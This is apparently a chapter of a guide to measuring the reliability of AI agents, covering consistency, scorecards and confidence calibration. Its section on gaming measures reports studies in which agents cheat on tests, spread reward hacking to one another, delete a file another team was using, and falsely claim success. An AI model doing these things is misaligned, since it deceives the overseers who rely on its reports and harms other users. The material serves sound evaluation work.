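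Two further metrics compare the steps an agent takes in different trials, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the customer's identity, pays the refund and writes a message. In a second trial, it swaps the first two steps. The mix of actions is identical, which scores 1, but two of the four positions differ, so the sequence scores 0.5. For a refund agent, this variation is harmless as long as the identity check comes before the payment. A final consistency metric falls as cost, time and the number of tool calls vary more between trials.

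Robustness compares the success rate under changed conditions with the normal one:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate (at most 1)

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to tool faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions by dividing the agent's success rate under each change by its normal success rate. If the refund agent passes 90% of tasks normally and 81% with reworded requests, its robustness to wording is 0.9. An agent that falls from 50% to 45% also gets 0.9, so the ratio is of little use without the success rate.

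Predictability covers the agent's stated confidence, including its calibration, its discrimination and the Brier score, which combines the two. Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm that does:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those runs)

A run's severity is that of its worst violation: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

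The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. If safety made up a quarter of the score, an agent that did catastrophic harm in 1% of its runs would lose only 0.0025. They instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

The same objection applies to the safety score. An agent that commits a high-severity violation, such as paying a refund to a stranger, in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation, such as leaving a ticket open, in 4% of runs. The refund scorecard therefore lists a separate count for each level of severity.

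### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after faulty ones were removed. Each agent tried every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, added tool faults and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for rule violations.

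Over these two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Agents often failed a task they had solved in another trial. They tended to take the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Most agents handled tool faults and altered formats well, but some performed much worse when the task was reworded. The fault test may have been too easy. It injected faults into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software retries each of those calls up to three times. About nine in ten then succeed, so only about 2% of all calls would have returned a fault to the agent.

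Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. These models had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at telling which tasks they had failed. Even on the airline tasks, every model was severely overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by setting aside the runs they were least sure of. The airline figures for discrimination are probably based on little data, because a good model fails few of the 26 tasks.

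The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which should also worry a refund shop most.

Rabanser and colleagues then compared the 26 sound airline tasks with the full set of 50. On the sound tasks, the agents were more accurate and looked much better calibrated. Consistency and robustness showed no reliable improvement.

A faulty answer key can make an agent look overconfident. Suppose the refund agent states 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and handles 90 of them correctly. The answer keys for 20 tasks reject correct work, and the agent handled 18 of those tasks correctly. Its measured success rate is therefore 72%, so it seems overconfident by 18 points even though its stated confidence matched its true success rate. Before a team concludes that its agent is overconfident, it should have people check the tasks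 that the agent failed with high confidence, because some of those failures will be errors in the key.

The study used one harness per benchmark, so another harness could produce a different profile with the same model. It also relied on an AI judge for its safety results. A team can reuse the study's formulas but has to measure its own agent.

### Two traps in comparing agents

Suppose reviewers read 100 random runs from each of two agents. They find 4 failures in the first sample and 7 in the second, so the scorecards show success rates of 96% and 93%. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 9.3-point advantage for the first agent to a 3.3-point advantage for the second. Because the interval includes zero, the reviews don't show which agent fails less often.

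Even if 96% and 93% were the true rates, the worse agent would tie or score higher in about one such comparison in five. Reviewers would need to read about 900 runs from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting this 3-point difference. A league table that shows only percentages will therefore often rank agents by chance.

More reviews don't help with the second trap, which arises when agents do different work. Suppose the shop sends most of its hard cases, such as refunds split between several cards, to its best agent:

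| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Share of hard cases | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 97% | 75% | 70% | 81.6% |
| Agent B | 95% | 70% | 10% | 92.5% |

Agent A is better at both kinds of work, but its overall rate is 10.9 points lower. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox. A manager who saw only the last column might replace the better agent.

A team can correct for this by applying both agents' success rates to the same mix of work, just as it reweights an offline score to match live traffic. If the two agents handle equal numbers of runs, 40% of all cases are hard. With that mix, agent A would succeed in 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 75% = 88.2% of cases and agent B in 85.0%.

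This adjustment needs enough reviews of each kind of case. A random sample of 200 of agent B's runs would contain about 20 hard ones. If 14 of those succeeded, the 95% interval for its success rate on hard cases would run from 48% to 85%. The shop should review a larger share of agent B's hard cases and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

The team also has to define a hard case by facts that the agent can't influence, such as the number of cards on the order. If it used the number of messages instead, an agent that confused its customers would make easy cases look hard and get credit for difficult work. Where possible, the shop can avoid the problem by assigning requests to the two agents at random.

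### A scorecard for a business-analysis agent

In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (November 2026), Ren and Ahn built a scorecard for a deployed agent and then tested the scorecard itself. The agent, SharpInsight, answers business questions in Chinese and writes long reports. Ren and Ahn's team operates it, so they had full access to the logs but also a stake in the results.

The first step was to check which logged turns came from real requests. Of the raw turns (a user's message and the agent's response), 16.1% came from an internal test account or from clicks on suggested prompts. Those clicks often returned a stored report, so only 0.2% of their reports failed to complete, compared with 7.9% for real requests. Including them would have made the agent look more reliable than it was for its users. After cleaning, 8,537 turns by 1,136 users remained.

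The scorecard examines this work at four levels, from a single step to a user's whole history:

| Level | What it covers | Result for SharpInsight |
|---|---|---|
| Span | One model or tool call | Normal-mode turns without a thinking step failed 15.7% of the time, those with one 0.0% |
| Trace | All the steps in one turn | 3.6% of turns failed |
| Conversation | One session with a user | 5.6% of sessions contained a failure, and 16.7% of those with five or more turns |
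| Engagement | A user's sessions and later actions | 10.3% of users met a failure; after a session that ended in failure, 38.6% of next sessions repeated the request, against 6.4% after a success |

The same failures affect 3.6% of turns and 10.3% of users, so a scorecard has to state which unit it counts, such as turns or users. The levels also help with different problems. Engineers can use a missing thinking step to decide where to look, though it may accompany the failure without causing it. When a user repeats a request a few minutes later, the team can see that the failure mattered to that user.

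Across these levels, the scorecard has seven components. The last column suggests a version of each for the refund agent.

| Component | What it asks | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Is this real use, and is the evidence complete? | Exclude staff test accounts |
| Execution | Did the software run correctly? | Did every payment call return a result? |
| Substance | Was the work good? | Was the decision right and the explanation clear? |
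| Trajectory | What did the user go through? | Did the customer have to repeat the request? |
| Results | Did the outcome last? | Did the customer return about the same refund? |
| Conduct | Did the agent follow its rules? | Did the identity check come before payment? |
| Adjudication | Can the evaluators be trusted? | Do two judges agree? |

Ren and Ahn had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 107 conversations, chosen to include many difficult ones. At least one component flagged 55 of them, but Execution flagged only 6, so a team that watched only for software errors would have missed the other 49. Trajectory, which detects signs such as a user repeating a request or restoring lost context, raised most of the flags that came from only one component. No person has checked the flags yet, so some of the 49 may be false alarms.

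A single-turn conversation with no sign of trouble counts as unknown rather than as a success. The team looks at whether that user came back later and why.

### Yes-or-no items and overall scores

For most components, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report has a conclusion or whether the user gave up, and a fixed program turns the answers into a score. The alternative is to ask the model for an overall rating from 1 to 5.

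To compare the checklist with overall ratings, Ren and Ahn had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same answers separately. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. It was 0.86 for the checklist and 0.81 for overall ratings. The gain was larger for the outcome of a whole conversation. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81 when a program derived the outcome from yes-or-no observations and 0.63 when the models chose the label directly.

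The comparison of 0.86 with 0.81 is somewhat biased towards the checklist, because its score uses only the six items on which the two models agreed well enough, while the most disputed parts of the overall rating couldn't be removed. Both judges also come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes. Regardless of this gap, yes-or-no items help the team see why the refund agent's score fell. They can show that the agent stopped stating the refunded amount, whereas a drop in the overall rating from 4.3 to 4.1 doesn't show what changed.

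Dropping disputed items can leave serious faults unmeasured. One item asked whether the agent had claimed more than it had done. Opus flagged 53 cases and Sonnet flagged 15, with a kappa of 0.21, so the item was dropped from the analysis until it could be better defined. False claims of success are among the most damaging faults an agent can have. A scorecard that omits them without saying so looks better than it should, so the refund scorecard includes a "Not measured" row.

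Agreement between judges also did not reveal the study's largest error. In the first evaluation, the judges saw only the beginning and end of long answers, to save money. For a typical long report, that was about 6% of the text. One checklist item was whether the report was free of contradictions, and about 90% passed. When the judges read 20 reports in full, only one (5%) passed. The average checklist score for those reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

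Twenty reports are a small sample, but even the top of the 95% interval is only about 24%. The two models had agreed on the first result because both had read the same fragments. A separate check on how much of each answer reached the judges revealed the mistake. The shop can easily copy this check by recording what share of the transcript and the payment record the judge received for every judged run, and refusing to report a score when the share is too low.

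A simple program can be wrong too. One of SharpInsight's rules searched for a Chinese word for human assistance, but the word is also the first half of the term for artificial intelligence. As a result, 87% of the rule's matches were in text about AI.

### Testing the scorecard with random splits and planted defects

A scorecard that compares versions can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real decline. Ren and Ahn used their existing logs to test for both errors without releasing anything.

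To measure false alarms, they split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures, including failures, response times and repeated requests. Both halves had used the same agent, so any significant difference was a false alarm. A test that treated every turn as independent produced at least one false alarm in 98% of splits.

Checking seven measures accounts for only part of this. If the measures were independent and each test worked as intended, about 28% of splits would produce a false alarm. Most of the rest came from treating one user's turns as separate evidence, because a few heavy users, like the shop's wholesaler, can shift a rate. Ren and Ahn therefore switched to a test that groups turns by user, and used half of the splits to set the threshold for each measure. In the other half, at least one of the seven measures produced a false alarm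 in 4.5% of splits.

To test for missed declines, they planted defects in the logs of one half of the users. They blanked some answers, repeated some users' requests, inserted sentences that broke a rule and lengthened response times. They ran each test 300 times at each strength of defect, recalculating the scorecard each time. The table gives the increase in each defect that the scorecard caught 80% of the time.

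| Measure | Normal level | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed turns | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Failed long reports | 8.0% | 9.7 points |
| Response time | 40 seconds | 46% |
| Repeated requests | 13.6% | 18.1 points |
| Repeated requests after a failure | 51.5% | 35.5 points |
| Forbidden disclosures | 1.6% | 2.1 points |
| Misused templates | 1.1% | 1.5 points |

With about 570 users in each half, the scorecard can reliably detect an increase in failures only if the rate nearly doubles, and an increase in repeated requests only if the rate more than doubles. If it shows no significant decline, a team with this much traffic can rule out only a large decline. Halving the detectable increase takes about four times as many users.

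Ren and Ahn spread the planted defects randomly across users. Real faults may be harder to catch because they can be concentrated in a few people, as with a fault that affects only customers with gift cards. The test also did not cover answer quality, which is measured through sampled reviews, and the scorecard has not yet been used to judge a real release.

The refund shop can run both tests in an afternoon. It would split last month's customers at random a few thousand times and count the false alarms. Then it would copy the logs, edit them so that 1% of the refunds go to the wrong card, and check whether the scorecard detects the change. If it doesn't, the team should add a more direct check, such as a program that compares the cards on every run, before collecting more data.

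### Gaming the measures

When a team or an agent has a reason to raise a number, the number can rise without the work improving. Two measures in SharpInsight's data would have rewarded failure. Normal-mode answers that arrived within five seconds failed 38.7% of the time, so a speed target would have favoured some of the worst replies. Users were also more likely to return within seven days after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), because many came back to try again.

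Ren and Ahn require that a measure not improve when an earlier stage of the work gets worse. The return rate failed this test because it was higher after a failure than after a success, so they stopped counting returns in which the user repeated the request. The rate was then 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. They acknowledge that part of this reversal comes from the new definition, since it excludes the returns that failures cause.

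An agent can also game a measure directly. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Excluding passes that involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Explicit warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs but increased it in four of the models.

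Agents that work together can learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated. If the refund agent keeps a shared memory of past cases, the shop should delete the rejected runs from it, since labelling them as wrong may not be enough.

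A scorecard can give the success rate both with and without the runs that passed by cheating. Reviewers have to read some of the successful runs, as well as the failures, to find those cases. Pairing measures, such as handling time and repeat contacts, also makes gaming harder. If a refund agent closes tickets early, its handling time will improve, but more customers will come back about the same refund.

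The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The company keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

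*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using. Cheating rates vary widely between models, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, but the margins of error are also wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is less certain than their scores suggest. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated 4% of the time in every scenario.

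Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A shop choosing a model can use the tracker to see which candidates to be wary of, but the tracker can't replace a test of the shop's own agent, whose prompt and tools will create different incentives to misbehave.

### Whether to combine everything into one score

A manager responsible for several agents may want a single score for each, and there is a reasonable case for one. Someone eventually has to choose between a cheaper version and a more consistent one, which means weighing cost against consistency even if nobody writes the weights down. A formula makes the weights visible and applies the same ones to every version. A single score also makes long-term trends easier to see. Rabanser and colleagues needed one to show that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy, and they invite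 users to change its weights.

Two reasonable sets of weights can rank the same two versions of an agent differently. Suppose version A scores 0.96 for success, 0.70 for consistency and 0.90 for robustness, while version B scores 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90. With equal weights, B wins by 0.88 to 0.85. If success counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, A wins by 0.93 to 0.90.

Gray Swan's results pose the same problem because it reports each benchmark separately and the rankings differ. According to Faisal, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for cheating least, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A shop whose agent opens customers' attachments would weight these two results differently from one whose agent works only with internal records.

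A combined score also encourages people to improve whichever part is easiest to raise. Ren and Ahn keep their components separate for this reason, citing research on employees who neglect the parts of a job that their pay doesn't depend on. With a weighted total, an agent could send more refunds to the wrong card and still keep the same score if its team made replies cheaper.

On balance, separate fields are the better basis for judging an agent. If the shop also wants a combined score to follow trends, it should fix the weights before seeing the results and leave rule violations out, as the Princeton researchers do. It can then check whether the ranking changes under a few other reasonable sets of weights. If it does, the managers should decide openly whether they care more about success on an average request or about treating identical requests alike.

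## Measuring whether stated confidence matches outcomes

The refund scorecard lists two measures of confidence quality, a calibration error of 6 points and a discrimination of 0.71. Both come from comparing the agent's estimates with checked outcomes.

### Obtaining a confidence estimate

A team can ask for an estimate before, during or after a run, depending on how it will use it. For example, it could use an estimate made before the run to send a difficult refund request straight to staff, one made during the run to stop the agent before it pays, and one made afterwards to help decide which refunds a person checks.

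The agent can make the confidence estimate itself, or a second model can review the run and make it. Self-reports take little extra compute because the agent already has the whole run in its context. A reviewer takes more, but the team can tell it to look for mistakes.

A program can also estimate a model's confidence without asking it, by using the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote or by measuring how often repeated runs agree. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicts success on coding tasks from the model's internal activity. But Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial providers expose neither token probabilities nor internal activity, and that repeating every step multiplies the cost. Asking the model is therefore the only practical choice for most companies.

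The way a prediction is requested can affect the result. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, note that asking an agent to predict its running time in the same turn as the work might change how long it works. Asking in a separate session avoids this. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, switched off models' hidden reasoning when asking them to predict their success on short programming tasks, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its prediction.

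### Fixing the predicted event in advance

The question "How confident are you?" doesn't specify which outcome the agent should be confident about. Suppose the refund agent's last tool call is correct in 97% of runs, the refund is correct in 90%, and the customer needs no further help in 80%. An agent that always states 90% is underconfident about the tool call, right about the refund, and overconfident that the customer needs no further help. A team that chooses the event after seeing the outcomes can pick the one that makes the agent look best.

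In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents do simulated household tasks and report which of a task's requirements they have met. The stated confidence is the probability that this list is exactly right, with nothing missing or added. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asks at every step for the probability that the whole run will succeed. Whether the current step is correct would be harder to define, because several actions may be reasonable.

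Matsnev separates an agent's confidence in its next action from its doubt about whether the request is complete. A single low confidence score could mean that the task is hard or that the customer forgot to say which lamp was broken. In the second case, the agent should ask the customer.

Some numbers between 0 and 100 are predicted scores rather than probabilities. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how well they had done on a programming task. An answer of 80 meant a predicted test score of 80%, not an 80% chance that the program was fully correct.

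The refund shop could ask the agent for "the probability that, in seven days, the payment record will show the correct refund on the card that paid, with no rule broken". It also has to decide in advance how to count cases handed to staff and runs without an estimate. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, counts missing claims of success separately from wrong ones, because a run can hit its budget limit before the agent reports. Hathidara fills in 50% when an estimate is missing or unreadable, which keeps the run in the data but adds an estimate the agent never made.

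### Calibration error

Suppose a coding agent states its confidence after each of 200 runs. A run succeeds if the fix passes a set of tests the agent hasn't seen.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| All runs | 200 | 136 | 0.68 | |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, weighted by each group's share of the runs:

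ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08

The agent's average confidence is 0.76, so it is also overconfident by 0.08 overall. The two figures match because no group was underconfident. If some groups were overconfident and others underconfident, the errors would partly cancel in the overall figure but not in the ECE.

Agents state many different confidence levels, so a program first sorts the runs into bins, such as one for all runs with stated confidence from 80% to 90%. Some studies use bins of equal width and others put equal numbers of runs in each bin. The two methods can give different results for the same data.

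Chance also raises the ECE, because gaps in either direction count as error. With the group sizes in the table, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have an average ECE of about 0.04. The team should therefore compare its ECE of 0.08 with 0.04 rather than with zero.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. A success at 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the total, while a failure at 0.9 adds 0.81. For the coding agent:

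Brier score = (80 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.9² + 42 × 0.3² + 18 × 0.7² + 40 × 0.5²)/200 = 0.198

An agent gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If a run has a 70% chance of success, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 0.9 gives 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty

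- **Miscalibration** is the weighted average of the squared gaps: 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0095.
- **Resolution** measures how far each group's success rate lies from the overall rate of 0.68: 0.5 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.33² = 0.0291.
- **Base uncertainty** depends only on the overall success rate: 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176.

The total is 0.0095 − 0.0291 + 0.2176 = 0.198. An agent that stated 68% on every run would score 0.2176. The coding agent does better because its stated confidence separates runs into groups with different success rates, though it loses a little because its confidence doesn't match the success rate in two of the groups. About three-quarters of the resolution comes from the 40 runs where it stated 50%, so its stated confidence is most informative when it expresses doubt.

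Comparing raw Brier scores across agents with different success rates is misleading because the score depends partly on the success rate. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs can score 0.0475 by stating 95% confidence every time, even if it can't tell which runs failed.

### AUROC, and why calibration is not enough

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success ranks above every failure.

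The coding agent has 136 successes and 64 failures, which make 8,704 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 4,612 pairs, and the two are tied in 2,720. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (4,612 + 1,360)/8,704, or 0.69.

A second agent with the same outcomes that states 68% confidence on every run would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. If the team has time to check 40 runs, it will find 26 failures by checking the coding agent's least confident ones, even though the coding agent is less calibrated. The second agent's runs all have the same stated confidence, so the team can only pick among them at random and will find about 13 failures.

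An agent can also be badly calibrated but still give every success a higher confidence than every failure. An agent that states 99% on every success and 98% on every failure has an AUROC of 1 and an ECE of 0.32. A team that knew this pattern could find every failure by checking the runs below 99%.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a method that estimates confidence as the probability a second model gives to the agent's final action. On SWE-bench Verified, the method was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.10, close to the best result of 0.09. Its estimates averaged 69%, near the actual success rate of about 73%. But its AUROC was 0.47, so the estimates were no better than chance at separating good fixes from bad ones.

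### Overconfidence in coding agents

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes several files. For each task, a separate reviewer built on the same model as the agent estimated the chance of success. For estimates made before the run, the reviewer could read the code but not execute or change it. For estimates made after the run, it also saw the proposed fix. In another version, the reviewer was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

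| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the run | Predicted after the run | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average is far too high. The Brier scores are also worse than a team could get by predicting each model's overall success rate for every task. For Claude, this method would score 0.20, while the reviewers scored between 0.26 and 0.36.

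Faulty tasks may explain some of the 34- to 55-point gaps between the estimates made after the run and the actual results, but not all, because Dan and colleagues discarded only about one in eight of the benchmark's tasks.

Looking for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, an agent had to make a library website return a new identifier. An ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line fix and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs gave the fix only 25% after noticing that a later function would still leave out the identifier, and the fix did fail. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

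With GPT, the bug-finding instruction lowered confidence almost as much on successful fixes (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). It made the reviewer less confident overall without making it better at finding failures. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on failed fixes than on successful ones, but with so few tasks those differences could be due to chance.

The study is too small to settle which method ranks runs best. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) before the run and 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) after it. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the run than in an ordinary review afterwards, but none of the individual differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty.

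Growing doubt during a run doesn't always predict failure. Claude's average confidence in success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell more over successful runs (46 points) than over failed ones (38 points).

Asking several models is not a safeguard if they are all overconfident. Before the runs, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

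### Results on newer models

Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in newer models, but several 2026 studies still find large errors. King and colleagues took runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 and asked GPT-5.6 Sol how likely each run was to have succeeded. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office workflows where 39% of the runs succeeded, Sol's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.58, compared with 0.61 for stating 100% every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, meaning its estimates distinguished successful runs from failed ones no better than chance.

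Their own method breaks the claim that the agent completed its task into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is gone" and "the fix introduced no new defects". A model searches the transcript for evidence on each claim and estimates its probability, and a program multiplies the probabilities. With the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B as the reviewer, the method reduced the ECE on the office tasks from 0.49 to 0.13 and cost $0.04 to $0.07 per run.

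Ranking barely improved, with AUROC rising from 0.60 to 0.62. On programming runs by Claude Opus 4.7, AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54. Multiplying the probabilities of individual claims probably explains much of this pattern, because it lowers the overall estimate. Five claims at 95% each give 77%, which helps if most estimates are too high.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared agents' estimates of their own scores with their actual scores in preliminary tests on ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. Of the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, sometimes giving itself more than 90% for programs that scored below 50%, while Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

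However, Opus 5 averaged 96.8%, so it had little room to overestimate. On one task where both models did badly, each guessed about 70%, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across 11 models, which were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A change in an agent's calibration may therefore mean only that its work has become easier or harder.

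Small models can be especially overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 points, while two models with about 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. A company that switches to a smaller model to save money should measure calibration again.

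In *CodeActionBench*, three recent agents had to say only whether they had succeeded, and they falsely claimed success in 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. OpenAI's Astra most often ended with a correct assessment, so newer models may be getting better at judging their own success, but the comparison covers only 75 attempts per agent.

### Confidence early in a long run

If confidence predicted failure early, a team could stop bad runs and save money. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on research questions that often took dozens of searches and page visits. They used five open-weight models: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each agent stated its confidence at every step.

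At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the measures based on token probabilities did better than 0.60. Even 90% of the way through, they were all below 0.70.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this to changes of direction. An agent may be 70% confident in a line of search that it abandons two steps later, so that confidence is weak evidence about the final answer. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one detected change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last change, but the correlation rose over the five steps after it.

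Coding agents' early confidence predicted outcomes better than research agents' did. On command-line tasks, confidence from three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Changes to files constrain what an agent can do next, and the agents changed direction less often in these tasks. Paying a refund similarly constrains a refund agent, but before that it mostly looks up information, so its early confidence may be as unreliable as a research agent's.

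These AUROCs are much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary reviews after a run. The difference may be because Li and colleagues asked the agents themselves, which had seen all their own actions, while Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers that saw only the finished fix. The tasks and models also differed, so neither study shows which approach is generally better.

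The confidence scores were inaccurate even though they ranked the runs well. Halfway through the research runs, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, with an expected calibration error of 0.34. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet models up to version 4.5 became more overconfident as they worked. The eight models Yang and colleagues studied also overestimated their current progress more often in later stages, although their forecasts of the final result improved.

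### Correcting confidence from past outcomes

If an agent's errors are regular, a team can correct them with a formula. The usual one, called Platt scaling, works on log-odds:

corrected confidence = sigmoid(a × logit(p) + b)

Here p is the stated confidence and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. The sigmoid turns the result back into a probability. The shift, b, moves every estimate up or down. The scale, a, spreads the estimates out if it is above 1 and pulls them towards 50% if it is between 0 and 1. A program picks the values of a and b that make the past outcomes most likely. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) explains that the advantage of using log-odds is that the formula leaves already calibrated estimates unchanged, because a = 1 and b = 0 in that case.

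For the coding agent's 200 runs, the best values are about a = 0.81 and b = −0.26. The formula turns 0.9 into 0.82, 0.7 into 0.61 and 0.5 into 0.44. Average confidence now equals the success rate of 68%, and the ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.056. The ECE doesn't reach zero because two adjustable numbers can't fix three groups separately. For example, the 0.7 group's confidence was exactly right before the correction and is now too low.

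The values are also uncertain. With only 200 runs, the 95% interval for a is about 0.46 to 1.17. To check whether a correction works, the team should fit it on some runs and test it on others. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* divides its data into ten parts and corrects each part with a formula fitted to the other nine. All runs from the same customer should go into the same part.

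Corrections can be large. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives an example in which the model's median confidence for a group of decisions was 99.9%. With a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, the formula reduces that to 78%. According to the paper, the fit can also become unstable when nearly all the estimates are close to 100%. An estimate of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so a program has to replace it with a value such as 99.9% first.

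### Why the formula doesn't improve ranking

As long as *a* is positive, correction keeps runs in the same order of confidence. AUROC depends only on this order, so the coding agent's AUROC stays at 0.69. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that correction improved the Brier scores of four models by 0.077 to 0.102 while leaving their ranking ability almost unchanged.

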